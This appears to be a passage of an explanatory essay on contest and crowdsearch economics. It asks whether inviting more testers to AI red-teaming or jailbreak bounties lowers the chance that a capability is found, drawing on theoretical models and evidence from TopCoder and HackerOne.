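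| Invited | P if everyone searches | P with even costs | P with costs mostly near the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 11% |
| 4 | 34% | 31% | 13% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 17% |
| 20 | 88% | 71% | 21% |

P rises down every column. But when most costs are near the maximum, inviting twenty testers gives the sponsor a 21% chance of success, about the same as having two committed testers.

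### Doubt about whether the capability exists

Testers do not know whether there is anything to find. This doubt and a low q both reduce a tester's chance of being paid, but they affect the number of invitees differently.

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) assumes that each flaw exists with a probability μ that everyone knows. A searcher's expected reward is then μ times what it would be if the flaw certainly existed, so μV replaces V in the threshold equation. If testers think a capability has a 30% chance of existing, a $10,000 bounty attracts as much searching as a $3,000 bounty for something they are sure is there. If the capability does exist, their chance of finding it is still q.

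In the example with even costs and a prize of $1,999, invitees who believe there is a 30% chance that the object exists act as if the prize were about $600. P, the chance of success if the object does exist, is then 60% with one invitee, 71% with two, 78% with three and 82% with four. Adding invitees no longer lowers P in this range, but P is lower at each group size than it would be if the invitees were certain that the object exists.

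The difference appears when the sponsor raises the prize to compensate. A prize of about $6,663 restores the effective prize to $1,999, and P again falls as the number of invitees rises from one to four. If q is below its critical value, no prize could make P fall. So a developer can conclude that a long list is safe if the search is hard enough, but not just because testers are sceptical.

Doubt also makes a clean result less reassuring, because testers who doubt that the object exists may not search for it. Suppose a regulator agrees with the testers that there is a 30% chance it exists, and two invitees report nothing under the original $1,999 prize. If the regulator assumed that both had searched, with q = 1, its estimate would drop to zero. But there is a 29% chance that neither would find the object if it existed, so the estimate should drop only to 11%.

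### Very large crowds

As more people are invited, the entry threshold falls towards the lowest cost any invitee might have. The effect on P then depends on whether that cost is zero.

P approaches 100% if some people have search costs at or near zero, or negative costs, meaning they enjoy the search enough to do it without a prize. If costs are spread evenly from zero upward, inviting four times as many people roughly halves the threshold and doubles the expected number of searchers. The extra searchers are people with search costs near zero.

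If everyone has at least some real cost, P approaches a ceiling below 100%. Gersbach and colleagues show that the expected number of searchers settles at a value κ (kappa), which solves

lowest cost = V × (1 − e^(−qκ)) / κ,

where e is now the constant 2.718. The ceiling on P is 1 − e^(−qκ). In their example, the prize is 1, q is one-half and costs run evenly from 0.25 to 1.25. The number of searchers settles at 3.19 and P at 79.7%. Ten invitees give 48%, a hundred give 74% and two thousand give 79%. When costs instead run from 0 to 1, a hundred invitees are enough for 99%.

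To put the ceiling in dollars, suppose the bounty is $25,000, the amount OpenAI offered in 2025, and each tester who searches has a one-in-ten chance of success.

| Lowest search cost of any invitee | Expected number of searchers in a very large crowd | Ceiling on P |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 50 | 99% |
| $1,000 | 22 | 89% |
| $1,500 | 11 | 68% |
| $2,000 | 5 | 37% |
| $2,500 or more | 0 | 0% |

If a serious search costs at least $2,000 (ten hours of a professional's time at $200 an hour), testers offered a bounty of this size would find the object at most about 37% of the time, no matter how many people were invited. This assumes testers care only about the money and know how large the crowd is.

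A ceiling on P does not necessarily mean that a larger crowd does worse, because P may rise towards the ceiling from below, as it does in the published example. Gersbach and colleagues prove that P eventually rises with n if participation does not become infinitely sensitive to the threshold near the lowest cost. They conjecture that the result holds much more generally. But their condition always fails when the lowest cost is above zero. Nobody searches when the threshold equals that cost, so the percentage increase in participation when the first people enter is unlimited.

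The conjecture fails when costs are positive and very similar. Suppose that costs are spread evenly from $1,000 to $1,100, the prize is $2,000 and q = 1. One invitee is certain to find the object. With two invitees, the chance that at least one finds it is 99%. It is 93% with three, 83% with ten and 80% with a hundred, and it keeps falling towards a limit of just under 80%.

Like the high-cost example, this one also has an equilibrium in which one person searches and everyone else stays out. Arbitrum's *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, a summary of an early version of the model, mentions unequal equilibria when costs are evenly spread. So the chance of success falls permanently only if invitees have nearly identical costs and cannot coordinate.

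P also falls only if the object is fairly easy to find. For any cost distribution, Gersbach and colleagues give a value of q, each tester's chance of finding the object, below which P always rises with more entrants. For costs between $1,000 and $1,100, that value is about 0.083, so even in this unfavourable case P would not fall for a capability that each tester has a 5% chance of finding. Costs this similar also seem unlikely unless the testers are all recruited from one profession at one going rate.

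### Searchers who can adjust their effort

In other contest models, people decide how long to keep going. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) models a contest in which nobody knows at the start whether the innovation the sponsor wants is possible. Searchers choose their effort from moment to moment, and they become more pessimistic with each period without success.

Suppose the sponsor announces any success at once and gives the first finder the whole prize. All the searchers then see the same run of failures, and they all give up when the chance that success is possible no longer justifies the cost of continuing. A larger group reaches that point sooner but does the same total amount of searching. P is therefore the same for one searcher or a hundred, and rivalry does not by itself make a larger group do worse.

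If the sponsor instead keeps successes secret until a deadline and divides the prize equally among everyone who succeeded, the number of searchers matters again. In one example, there is a 95% chance that the innovation is possible, so no search can have a higher chance of success than that. The formulas of Halac and colleagues give a lone searcher about a 93.2% chance of success and three searchers, the best number, about 94.8%. A group of fourteen or more is slightly less likely to succeed than a lone searcher.

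Secrecy can help because a searcher who has failed does not know whether the others have failed too. If the prize is shared, a searcher can still win something even if someone else has already succeeded. But the more people share it, the less each gains from carrying on. AI testers in a private bounty may also not know what the others have found. If only the first to succeed can win, this secrecy discourages them because the prize may already be gone.

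*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models a contest in which people pay for each attempt and submit their best result, and the best submission wins a single prize. If attempts are unlimited, competition drives the contestants' combined spending to exactly the value of the prize, on average. At $250 an attempt, a $25,000 prize therefore buys an average of 100 attempts in total, whether two contestants make about 50 each or fifty make about two each. A planner who can choose both the prize and the number of contestants does best with two, each of whom keeps searching until they find a very good result.

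When each contestant can make only a limited number of attempts, the effect of an extra rival depends on how much effort each attempt takes. If attempts take little effort, an extra rival can make each contestant more selective, because an ordinary result is less likely to win. In very large groups, extra rivals again discourage contestants. Larger groups can still be worthwhile if a few results are far better than the rest. This matters to a sponsor who wants the most severe jailbreak anyone can produce, but not to one who only needs to know whether a capability exists.

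Theories about a sponsor's profit don't necessarily support the claim about crowding out, because a bounty that is a worse deal for the sponsor may still make a flaw more likely to be found. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a company and outside hackers who all choose how hard to look for a single software flaw. More participants can make a bounty less attractive to the company, and the best reward may fall as the number of cooperative hackers grows. The developer of a dangerous model would need to know whether a forecast measured the sponsor's profit or the chance of discovery.

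## When weaker testers drive out a stronger one

In the basic model of Gersbach and colleagues, testers differ in ability only in how much it costs them to search. Those with the highest costs are therefore crowded out first, so the sponsor never loses someone who would have searched better than those who remain.

Real testers also differ in how likely they are to succeed. A virologist may be several times as likely as an enthusiastic amateur to find a biological capability, but may also give up far more income to look for it. If so many amateurs take part that the prize becomes too uncertain for the virologist, the sponsor loses its best searcher and keeps the amateurs. Gersbach and colleagues extend their model by giving each invitee their own probability of success. Everyone knows these probabilities, perhaps from past results, but search costs stay private.

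### One strong tester and many weak ones

A small example shows the danger most clearly when everyone also knows the costs. A sponsor offers a $100 prize. One strong tester has a 0.4 probability of finding the capability and a search cost of $30. Each weak tester has a probability of 0.05 and a cost of $2. As before, one finder chosen at random gets the whole prize.

Alone, the strong tester expects $40 and therefore searches. Now suppose w weak testers search as well. To win, the strong tester must find the object and then be the one chosen from everyone who found it. If k weak testers also found it, the chance of being chosen is 1/(k + 1). Averaging over the possible values of k gives the strong tester's chance of the prize:

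0.4 × [1 − 0.95^(w+1)] / [0.05(w + 1)].

With 11 weak testers, 0.95^12 is 0.540, so the fraction is 0.460/0.6, or 0.766. The strong tester then has a 0.306 chance of winning the prize, for an expected reward of $30.64, which is 64 cents more than the search costs. With 12 weak testers, the fraction falls to 0.749 and the expected reward to $29.95, five cents less than the search costs, so the strong tester doesn't search.

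The weak testers search in both cases. Even with 21 of them and the strong tester taking part, each weak tester can expect at least $2.60, and searching costs them only $2.

When the strong tester and 11 weak ones search, they all miss with probability 0.6 × 0.95^11, or 0.341, so P is 65.9%. When 12 weak testers search without the strong one, they all miss with probability 0.95^12, or 0.540, so P is 46.0%. Inviting the twelfth weak tester therefore lowers P by 20 percentage points, because the strong tester no longer takes part.

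| Weak testers | Strong tester's expected reward from searching | Does the strong tester search? | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 | Yes | 40.0% |
| 5 | $35.32 | Yes | 53.6% |
| 11 | $30.64 | Yes | 65.9% |
| 12 | $29.95 | No | 46.0% |
| 16 | $27.38 | No | 56.0% |
| 21 | $24.60 | No | 65.9% |

P does not get back to 65.9% until there are 21 weak testers, because it takes ten of them to match the strong tester's 40% chance. The sponsor therefore does badly when there are enough weak testers to deter the strong one but too few to make up for the loss. Weak testers are not bad value here, since ten of them spend $20 in total, less than the strong tester's $30. With 30 weak testers, the sponsor would have a 79% chance of success without the strong tester.

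### What a large drop requires

In this example, the strong tester's cost is close to the expected prize, so a small change in the competition changes whether they take part. If the search cost them $38, the third weak tester would drive them out and P would fall from 46% to 14%. At $20, they would stay until the 32nd weak tester joined, and P would fall only from 88% to 81%. At $10, they would never leave, because no more than 36 weak testers would find it worthwhile to join.

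In general, the strong tester leaves only when the weak testers together are likely enough to find the capability that they threaten its chance of winning the prize. When it leaves, the overall chance of finding the capability falls by the strong tester's probability of finding it multiplied by the probability that all the weak testers miss it. The table below gives approximate figures for many weak testers, each with a small chance of success.

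| Strong tester's cost, as a share of the reward they would expect alone | Weak testers' combined chance of success when the strong tester leaves | P lost by the departure, if the strong tester's q is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 36 points |
| 90% | 19% | 32 points |
| 75% | 45% | 22 points |
| 50% | 80% | 8 points |

Testers with no chance of finding the object therefore drive nobody away, since they never take the prize. A sponsor who adds a hundred such testers wastes administrative effort but keeps the specialist, as long as the specialist knows they have no chance.

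Driving out the strong tester can do only limited damage in a hard search, because losing one tester can never lower P by more than that tester's own chance of finding the capability. Suppose the capability is obscure, and the strong tester has a 4% chance of finding it and each weak tester a 0.5% chance. Costs are the same as before, and the sponsor raises the prize to $1,000 so that the strong tester would again expect $40 if working alone. The 121st weak tester now drives the strong one out, but P falls only from 47.4% to 45.5%. P can therefore drop by a large amount only if one person accounts for a large part of the group's chance of success.

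Uncertainty about the strong tester's cost also softens the drop. If the sponsor knows only that the cost is between $28 and $32, with every value equally likely, P falls gradually from 62% with nine weak testers to 54% with fifteen. If the range is $20 to $40, P rises with every weak tester added. A sponsor seldom knows an outsider's costs to within a few dollars in thirty, so it could rarely predict a sudden 20-point fall, even if one happened.

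The drop also depends on the strong tester having to choose between a full search and none. Suppose instead that the strong tester can choose in advance how many hours to spend, at $1.20 an hour, and tries their best ideas first, so that h hours give a finding probability of 1 − e^(−0.02h). Alone, they would work for about 25 hours, costing $31, with the same 40% chance as before. They would work for about 12 hours if there were 11 weak testers, and about 11 hours if there were 12. Adding that twelfth weak tester would raise P slightly, from 55% to 57%, and P would keep rising as more joined. P would be lower than if the strong tester made a full search, but each added weak tester would raise it by more than the strong tester's shorter search lowered it.

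An extra tester may therefore make a specialist drop out or only search for less time, depending on how much work the specialist must do before starting the search. A specialist who needs a week to learn an unfamiliar system and build tools for it would gain little from a half-length search and may not take part, while one who can open a chat window and start trying prompts can stop earlier.

### Why a better tester might leave first

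Gersbach and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict the example. When invitees differ in their finding probabilities but draw their costs from the same distribution, better finders have higher entry thresholds, because someone who is more likely to find the object will search at a higher cost. Other things being equal, the best tester should therefore be the last to leave.

The example is consistent with this result. When 12 weak testers search, the strong tester would join them at any cost up to $29.95, and each weak tester would search at any cost up to $3.83. The strong tester's threshold is about eight times as high, but searching costs them fifteen times as much. Each percentage point of chance of finding the capability costs the strong tester 75 cents and a weak tester 40 cents. Better testers leave first only if their search costs rise faster than their chances of success.

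That is plausible for people with scarce skills, because much of what a search costs them is income they could have earned elsewhere. In a laboratory experiment by Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), fewer people chose to enter a contest when their outside option was worth more. In bounty work, the people with the best outside options may often be the most skilled. But skill can also reduce the time or money a search takes, as when an expert already owns the right tools or needs two hours for something that takes a beginner two weeks. A sponsor can't tell from a tester's reputation alone which effect is larger.

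Economists have found similar reversals in other contests. *Effective contests* (Kaplan and Sela, 2010) found that in two-stage contests with entry costs, low-ability players can be more likely than high-ability players to enter, and also more likely to win.

### Screening by skill and adding an expert

Gersbach and colleagues show that a sponsor who sets a minimum skill level for testers can raise or lower P. They start from their example with mostly high costs, in which P falls as the group grows from two to four and has partly recovered by six. They then make the invitees' finding probabilities very slightly unequal, which hardly changes P. Cutting the group from four to the best two raises P, but cutting it from six to the best four lowers P. Admitting only the least skilled could also raise or lower P.

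Since the invitees in this argument are almost equally skilled, the result is about the number of people admitted. The example with one strong tester shows what can happen when skills differ widely. If 12 weak testers are on the list, turning one away brings the strong tester back and raises P from 46% to 66%. If there are 30, cutting them to 11 also brings the strong tester back, but P falls from 79% to 66% because the sponsor loses 19 weak testers to regain someone worth about ten of them.

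Adding an expert can also lower P. Gersbach and colleagues consider an expert who searches whatever the cost, for example because the sponsor covers it, and who competes for the prize on the same terms as everyone else. The expert's presence lowers everyone else's entry threshold, the highest cost at which they will search. Whether P rises or falls depends on how good the expert is.

An ordinary extra invitee might not search at all. If the expert's chance of finding the capability equals the chance that such an invitee would both search and succeed, adding the expert changes P by exactly as much as adding the invitee. So whenever an extra invitee would lower P, an expert with that chance of success would lower it too.

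In the example with mostly high costs, that level is 10.9%. Adding such an expert to a group of two lowers P from 31.06% to 29.24%. By the same equations, adding the expert would raise P only if their finding probability were above about 24%. The expert lowers P only by competing for the prize. If they searched without any claim on it, P would rise to about 39%.

In the other published example, where costs are evenly spread and the prize is $1,999, inviting even an expert with an 81% chance of success lowers P, though only from over 99.99% to 99.35%. The falls caused by experts, like those caused by ordinary invitees, are small and depend on all the invitees using the same threshold. An AI developer would face this problem only if it let its paid testers claim the bounty as well.

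### When people choose how hard to try

Another branch of contest theory is more encouraging about the strongest competitors. *Contest Architecture* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2004) studies contests in which people choose how much effort to make and whoever makes the most wins. No one gets their effort back, whether they win or lose, and the same effort is easier for more able people. Each person knows their own ability but knows only the distribution from which the others' abilities are drawn.

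With more contestants, the most able people try harder and the less able try less. If the cost of effort is proportional to the amount, total expected effort also increases. In a simple version of their model, ability, a, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a unit of effort costs 1/a dollars. With a $100 prize and n contestants, someone of ability a exerts 100 × a^n × (n − 1)/n units of effort.

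| Ability | 2 contestants | 3 contestants | 5 contestants | 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, the highest possible | 50 | 67 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 49 | 47 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Expected total for the whole group | 33 | 50 | 67 | 82 |

*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) explains the pattern by how much each person has to lose, and also finds it in contests on TopCoder, a programming platform. The weakest contestants hardly react to added rivals, because they already had almost no chance of winning and were making almost no effort. People in the middle already face many rivals of similar ability, which removes most of their expected gain, so they cut back when more join. The strongest can usually beat the others without full effort, and they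 work harder to stay ahead when the field grows.

Few people may work harder when the field grows. In the simple version, adding a contestant to a group of n raises effort only for people with ability above 1 − 1/n². That is the top 25% of people when the group grows from two to three, the top 4% from five to six, and the top 1% from ten to eleven. Someone at the 90th percentile tries harder in a group of three than in a group of two, but much less hard in a group of ten. A larger crowd may therefore inspire only a few of a sponsor's best testers to work harder.

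Economists have not always agreed that anyone works harder as a contest grows. In 2008 Terwiesch and Xu argued that every participant in an innovation contest makes less effort as the field grows, because each is less likely to win. In *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, Körpeoğlu and Cho (2018) showed that Terwiesch and Xu's formula for effort does not solve the equation they derived it from. Terwiesch and Xu had also wrongly assumed that people with more expertise always make more effort, but someone far ahead of the field may win without trying hard.

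Körpeoğlu and Cho identify two opposing effects of adding contestants on each contestant's effort. The chance of winning falls, but the runner-up a winner would have to beat is likely to be better. In the simple version of the model, effort is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning and by the expected ability of the runner-up. For the ablest possible contestant, the chance of winning stays at 100% however many people enter, while the runner-up's expected ability rises from 0.5 in a group of two to 0.9 in a group of ten. For someone of ability 0.5, the chance of winning falls from 50% to 0.2%, and a better runner-up cannot make up for that. After correcting the formula, Körpeoğlu and Cho found that admitting everyone is the sponsor's best policy in more cases than Terwiesch and Xu had concluded.

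Their model also gives the opposite result, with the weakest people leaving first, if everyone must pay the same fixed cost to enter on top of the cost of their effort. The weakest person who enters can win only if nobody better enters, so people with little expertise stay out. If the entry cost is a tenth of the prize, the top 90% of people enter when the sponsor invites two, the top 23% when it invites ten and the top 11% when it invites twenty. In this kind of contest, inviting more people drives out the weaker ones, and the best competitor has no reason to leave.

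### How much luck decides the winner

The two kinds of model give different results because luck matters much more in a search. In the effort contests of Moldovanu and Sela, the best contestant is sure to beat a weaker one in equilibrium, so adding weak rivals does not reduce the best one's chance of winning. In a search, a weak tester who finds the object by luck has as good a claim to the prize as an expert, and an expert who searches well but finds the same object a day later may get nothing.

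In an effort contest, a strong contestant can overtake a rival by working harder. But when a sponsor gives everyone who finds the object an equal chance of the prize, working harder makes a tester more likely to find it without giving them an advantage over others who do. More rivals therefore make each hour of searching less valuable, even to the best tester. A strict first-finder rule does reward speed, so a strong tester who stays in the search may start sooner or work longer days, which could bring the discovery forward without making it more likely.

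*Admission Policies in Parallel Contests* (Cohen, Rabi and Sela, 2025) uses a model between these extremes, in which each competitor's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If the value of winning stays the same, the paper's formulas imply that a new entrant makes a competitor work harder only if that competitor's chances of winning before and after the entry add up to more than 100%. For example, a favourite whose chance falls from 70% to 60% works harder, but one whose chance falls from 55% to 40% cuts back. Anyone who started with a chance of 50% or less also cuts back, so at most one competitor can respond to a new entrant by working harder.

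Cohen and colleagues focus on another way that weak entrants can put off strong ones. In their model, a win is worth less when the defeated rivals have poor reputations. Admitting weak entrants always increases total effort if the value of winning stays the same, but if that value drops enough, total effort can fall and strong competitors may move to a rival contest. A security researcher who enters a bounty partly to impress future employers might react this way if the sponsor began admitting anyone who applied. The more prestigious of two contests may still gain by admitting weaker people if few of its strong competitors leave.

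Any single prediction about effort deserves limited weight, because the effect of inequality varies between contest models. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) examines the common two-person models. Only one, along with its mathematical equivalents, exactly fits many economists' assumption that unequal ability reduces effort because the weaker side gives up and the stronger side can then relax. In others, greater inequality can increase total effort, or the answer depends on how one measures inequality. *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2025) finds that a sponsor who makes prizes more unequal can also encourage or discourage effort, depending on the mix of strong and weak contestants.

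The way an AI testing program chooses its winner is a better guide to which model applies than whether it is called a contest. The $25,000 that OpenAI offered for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 fits the search model fairly well, because the first jailbreak that gets the model to answer all five questions wins, even if a more elegant one arrives later. Weak testers can therefore reduce an expert's expected reward, but only to the extent that they have a real chance of finding a jailbreak first.

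The public competition described by Zou and colleagues is closer to an effort contest, at least for its awards based on the number of successful attacks. Competitors can climb the rankings by working harder, and luck tends to even out over hundreds of attempts. Adding a thousand beginners would do little to discourage someone who expected to finish near the top. But it could lead that person to skip a bounty for a single jailbreak if a few weeks of well-paid work elsewhere were already almost as attractive.

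## What happened when real contests took in more competitors

The best field evidence on the effect of extra rivals comes from TopCoder, which ran many near-identical programming contests at the same time with slightly different numbers of people. For each event, the company divided several hundred programmers into online "rooms" of at most 20 and gave every room the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them. People competed mainly for rank within their own room. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) analysed 645 of these problems from 2001 to 2007 in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*. They counted each room's work on each problem as a separate contest, for a total of 9,661.

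Rooms differed in size because the number of people attending rarely divided evenly by 20 and some who had signed up did not appear. Nobody knew how many rivals they would face until the contest opened, so a large room could not put anyone off coming. The study compares rooms that worked on the same problem, adjusting for the skill of the people in them, to estimate how an extra rival affects people who have already turned up. Almost all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people.

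### Average scores and best scores

A correct program earned fewer points the longer its author took, and an incorrect one earned nothing. The average score per problem was about 283 points.

| Change in score for each added rival | All problems | Problems from one field | Problems that combine fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score in the room | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

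The average score clearly fell, but the best score hardly changed. The true change in the best score could plausibly be anywhere from a four-point fall to a two-point rise. Extra rivals made most people do worse, but each also added a chance of an exceptional result, and these two effects on the best score roughly cancelled out.

The kind of problem made a large difference. TopCoder's designers classified problems by 16 fields, such as geometry or sorting, and about half belonged to only one. These problems usually had a standard method. In one, competitors had to work out how far a stack of playing cards could stick out over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 answers were correct. Problems that combined fields were harder to recognise. One about a basketball game needed geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted an answer and 47 got it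 right.

Adding competitors lowered even the best score on problems that had a standard method, but on problems that combined fields, the best score rose by 2.2 points. That rise could easily be chance, though the difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically clear.

The fall in the best score on standard problems is the closest Boudreau and colleagues come to showing that a larger group does worse at what a sponsor wants. But it probably does not mean that more rooms failed to solve the problem. If 82% of answers are correct, a room of 15 people will almost certainly produce at least one correct answer, though how quickly the best person finishes can still vary. A developer looking for a dangerous capability before a release might care about a delay of days, but finding the capability a little later is very different from missing it.

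On these estimates, going from 15 people to 20, an increase of a third, lowers the average score by about 23 points, or 8%. Even on standard problems, the average score fell by only about 14%. If five more people joined a hard search, each person's chance of success would have to fall by about a quarter before the group became less likely to succeed. The comparison is rough because a score is not a probability, but the measured discouragement is well short of what it would take to lower P.

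The study also measured correctness separately from speed. Each added rival lowered the share of correct entries by about 0.36 percentage points, so five would lower it by 1.8. If each person in a room of 15 has the same chance of solving the basketball problem as those who opened it, about 14%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. With 20 people and a chance of about 12% each, it is 92%. The larger room would be less likely to produce a success only if each person's chance started below about 7% and still fell by the full 1.8 points, a loss of at least a quarter.

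About three-quarters of the contests offered no cash, and extra rivals lowered average scores in those contests by about as much as in contests with cash prizes. TopCoder's members also competed for public ratings, which some employers used in hiring. So if a sponsor replaces a prize with a flat fee but publishes a ranking, testers may still compete to rank highly.

Everyone in these contests had the same 75 minutes, so effort meant how hard they concentrated. The results therefore show little about whether people would choose to start a search, or how long they would continue.

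### Who did worse and who did better

In the later TopCoder study, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti looked at individuals instead of rooms. The study covers 755 contests with cash prizes between 2005 and 2007, with 2,775 competitors. Prize winners received $110 on average. TopCoder assigned competitors to rooms at random, so those in larger rooms should not have differed systematically from those in smaller ones.

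Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms of 17 people with rooms of 19 and found the pattern described earlier, in which only the strongest competitors do better with more rivals. Only about 5% of the observations came from people skilled enough to do better. The pattern also appeared for most other pairs of room sizes, but not when the smaller room already had 18 or 19 people.

They then fitted Moldovanu and Sela's effort model to the data and used it to simulate contests that TopCoder had not run, so the results below are predictions.

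| Simulated change | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms of 25 people instead of 14, with the same prizes per room | −41 | +386 |
| The same change, with prizes raised in proportion to room size | +113 | +1,096 |
| Two skill divisions, with the upper one's share of the prize money raised from a half to seven-eighths: upper division | +121 | +1,226 |
| The same change: lower division | −73 | −330 |

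In the second row, the larger prizes cost the sponsor nothing extra. Putting the same people into larger rooms means fewer rooms, so the same prize money can fund larger prizes in each.

The simulated top scores deserve much less weight than the measured ones. The simulated rise of 386 points over 11 extra people is about 35 points per person, whereas the 2011 study found no detectable change in a room's best score. The simulated figure appears to describe a contestant at the very top of the skill range, whom few rooms contained. Rooms of 25 were also larger than any in the data. A sponsor should not expect its best result to improve this much from admitting more people alone.

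The later study also considers TopCoder's policy of letting anyone join, and finds little downside. But the platform had two safeguards. It capped each room at 20 competitors, so newcomers led to more rooms instead of more rivals per room, and it put weaker programmers in a separate division. Boudreau and colleagues point out that many historical contests had everyone compete in one challenge. A bounty for the first universal jailbreak works like those older contests, so TopCoder's experience does not show that such a bounty can safely admit everyone.

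### Facing stronger rivals

TopCoder's skill divisions also let researchers test how people respond to better opponents. Someone whose rating was just high enough for the upper division competed against much stronger programmers, while someone who narrowly missed it was among the best in the lower division. The two were almost equally skilled, so a difference in their performance should come from their opponents.

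*Motives, Gender, and Experience* (Heite, Hoisl and Widmann, 2025) applied this method to 1,677 programmers in 38 matches. On average, people performed 20% worse when they faced the stronger opponents. The effect was larger for women than for men, and larger for experienced contestants than for newer ones. The study also considered economic and achievement motives, but it highlights the differences by gender and experience.

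Performance can fall even when people try just as hard. *The effect of peer pressure on performance in crowdsourcing contests* reports a 17% gap at the same kind of boundary and finds that lower effort cannot explain it. A related analysis by Heite and Hoisl finds a 22% gap and reaches the same conclusion. Both attribute the gap to choking under pressure and a greater willingness to take risks.

If people try less because they expect to lose, a larger prize may restore their effort. If they perform worse under pressure, a larger prize could add to that pressure. If they take more risks, that could even help a search for a hidden capability. A programmer who tries an unusual method may lower their average score, but a sponsor that needs just one success may benefit when several people take different risks.

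Professional darts gives some evidence on the opposite worry, that weak opponents make strong players perform worse. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 matches between 2010 and 2020, using the random element in the draw. As the skill gap widened, the weaker player did worse and the stronger player did slightly better. Most of the improvement came from the most able players.

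So strong darts players did not try less hard once a match against a weak opponent had begun. But each match had two players, who had both already entered, and skill matters far more in darts than in a search that several people might complete by luck. The result therefore cannot show whether a crowd of weak testers would keep a specialist from joining a bounty.

### More researchers in bug bounties

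Bug bounties are more like AI testing than timed programming problems are, because researchers choose what to examine and for how long. But the evidence from them is harder to interpret, because companies do not assign researchers to programmes at random.

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. A programme with twice as many researchers had, on average, about 2.14 times as many rewarded bugs.

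This evidence against crowding out is weaker than it first appears, for two reasons. The data only record rewards, so they leave out anyone who searched and found nothing. A programme that drove away half its potential searchers would look like one with fewer researchers, and nobody could tell from the records that a shorter invitation list would have done better. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a company with many easy bugs will attract more researchers and reward more of them.

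These programmes also differed from the search for a single capability because they contained many bugs, and each researcher tended to find only a limited number in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues infer that people bring different skills and ways of thinking, so a newcomer may notice what others have missed. This is a good reason to expect more people to find more bugs in total, but the total can keep growing as people find ordinary bugs while a programme's one critical flaw stays hidden.

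The study does show researchers moving between programmes. Bug reports typically surged in the weeks after a programme launched and then declined. By the time a programme was ten times as old, it received reports at about 40% of the earlier rate. For each new programme launched in a given month, existing programmes each received about 1.2 fewer reports that month. Later bugs earned higher rewards on average, but not enough to make up for being harder to find.

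Researchers therefore seem to compare what different searches are likely to pay, as assumed in the crowdsearch model. But undiscovered bugs were probably what drew them to new programmes, since a launch also attracts other researchers, and anyone who mainly wanted to avoid rivals would have had reason to stay with the older programmes. The move to new programmes is evidence that researchers respond to opportunities elsewhere, but only indirect evidence that they respond to the number of competitors.

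### How strongly researchers respond to money

If bounty hunters respond only weakly to changes in rewards, they should also respond weakly to rivals, at least as far as money is concerned.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) compares the number of bugs reported before and after some programmes raised their rewards. When rewards doubled, monthly bug reports rose by roughly 20%, an elasticity of about 0.2. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) found a similarly weak response on HackerOne, with a median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2.

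In the crowdsearch model, responses this weak would make crowding out very unlikely to lower P. If the number of people searching responds to the prize with an elasticity of 0.2, adding an invitee lowers P only when each invitee already has more than about a 93% chance of both searching and finding the object. With the evenly spread costs used earlier, participation is about five times as sensitive, but the threshold is still 71.5%. A tester with a one-in-ten chance of finding an obscure capability is far below both thresholds.

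But the number of bugs doesn't directly measure the number of people searching. Existing researchers may have worked longer for the higher rewards, or newcomers may have searched and found nothing. The response to higher rewards was also significantly stronger for high-value bugs, which are more like a dangerous capability than routine flaws are. A market-wide average can also hide a few specialists who are close to leaving. A virologist who can earn $2,000 elsewhere may ignore a rise in the bounty from $500 to $1,000 but accept immediately at $2,100.

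With those qualifications, the evidence on rewards is more useful than the correlation between the numbers of researchers and bugs, because it bears directly on how much a lower expected reward would reduce searching and comes from people who could choose whether to search.

### A prediction about hackers who might attack

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* also concerns bounties, but its claims about the number of participants are predictions from the model mentioned earlier, not measurements. Hackers in the model can exploit the flaw as well as report it, and some would gain more from exploiting it than others. The bounty persuades some would-be attackers to report the flaw instead, and encourages other hackers with little to gain from an attack to start looking.

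Adding harmless hackers can cost the company more in bounties than it saves, but in the model their efforts always improve security because they compete with attackers and discourage them from searching.

The study's finding about duplicate reports also shows that the company's payoff doesn't depend only on how much people search. Penalising duplicates reduces useless reports, but in some cases it also lowers the company's payoff. Handling reports more efficiently usually helps, provided the technology is not too expensive.

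The model does not contradict Gersbach and colleagues, because its hackers can put in any amount of effort, however small, while theirs must choose between a full search and none. Field data would be needed to determine which choice real testers face.

### Whether people compete more than theory predicts

All the calculations of crowding out assume that people judge their chances correctly and stay away when a search is not worth it. Laboratory experiments give reason to doubt this. Boudreau and colleagues review experiments on all-pay auctions, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins. These auctions resemble contests in which nobody gets their effort back. In most of the experiments, players overbid, together spending far more than the prize is worth.

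Someone can enter contests rarely but spend heavily when they do, so overbidding is different from entering too often. In the experiment by Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, people entered less often when their alternative was worth more, as expected. But if the eagerness seen in auctions carries over to the decision to enter, more people will search than the model predicts.

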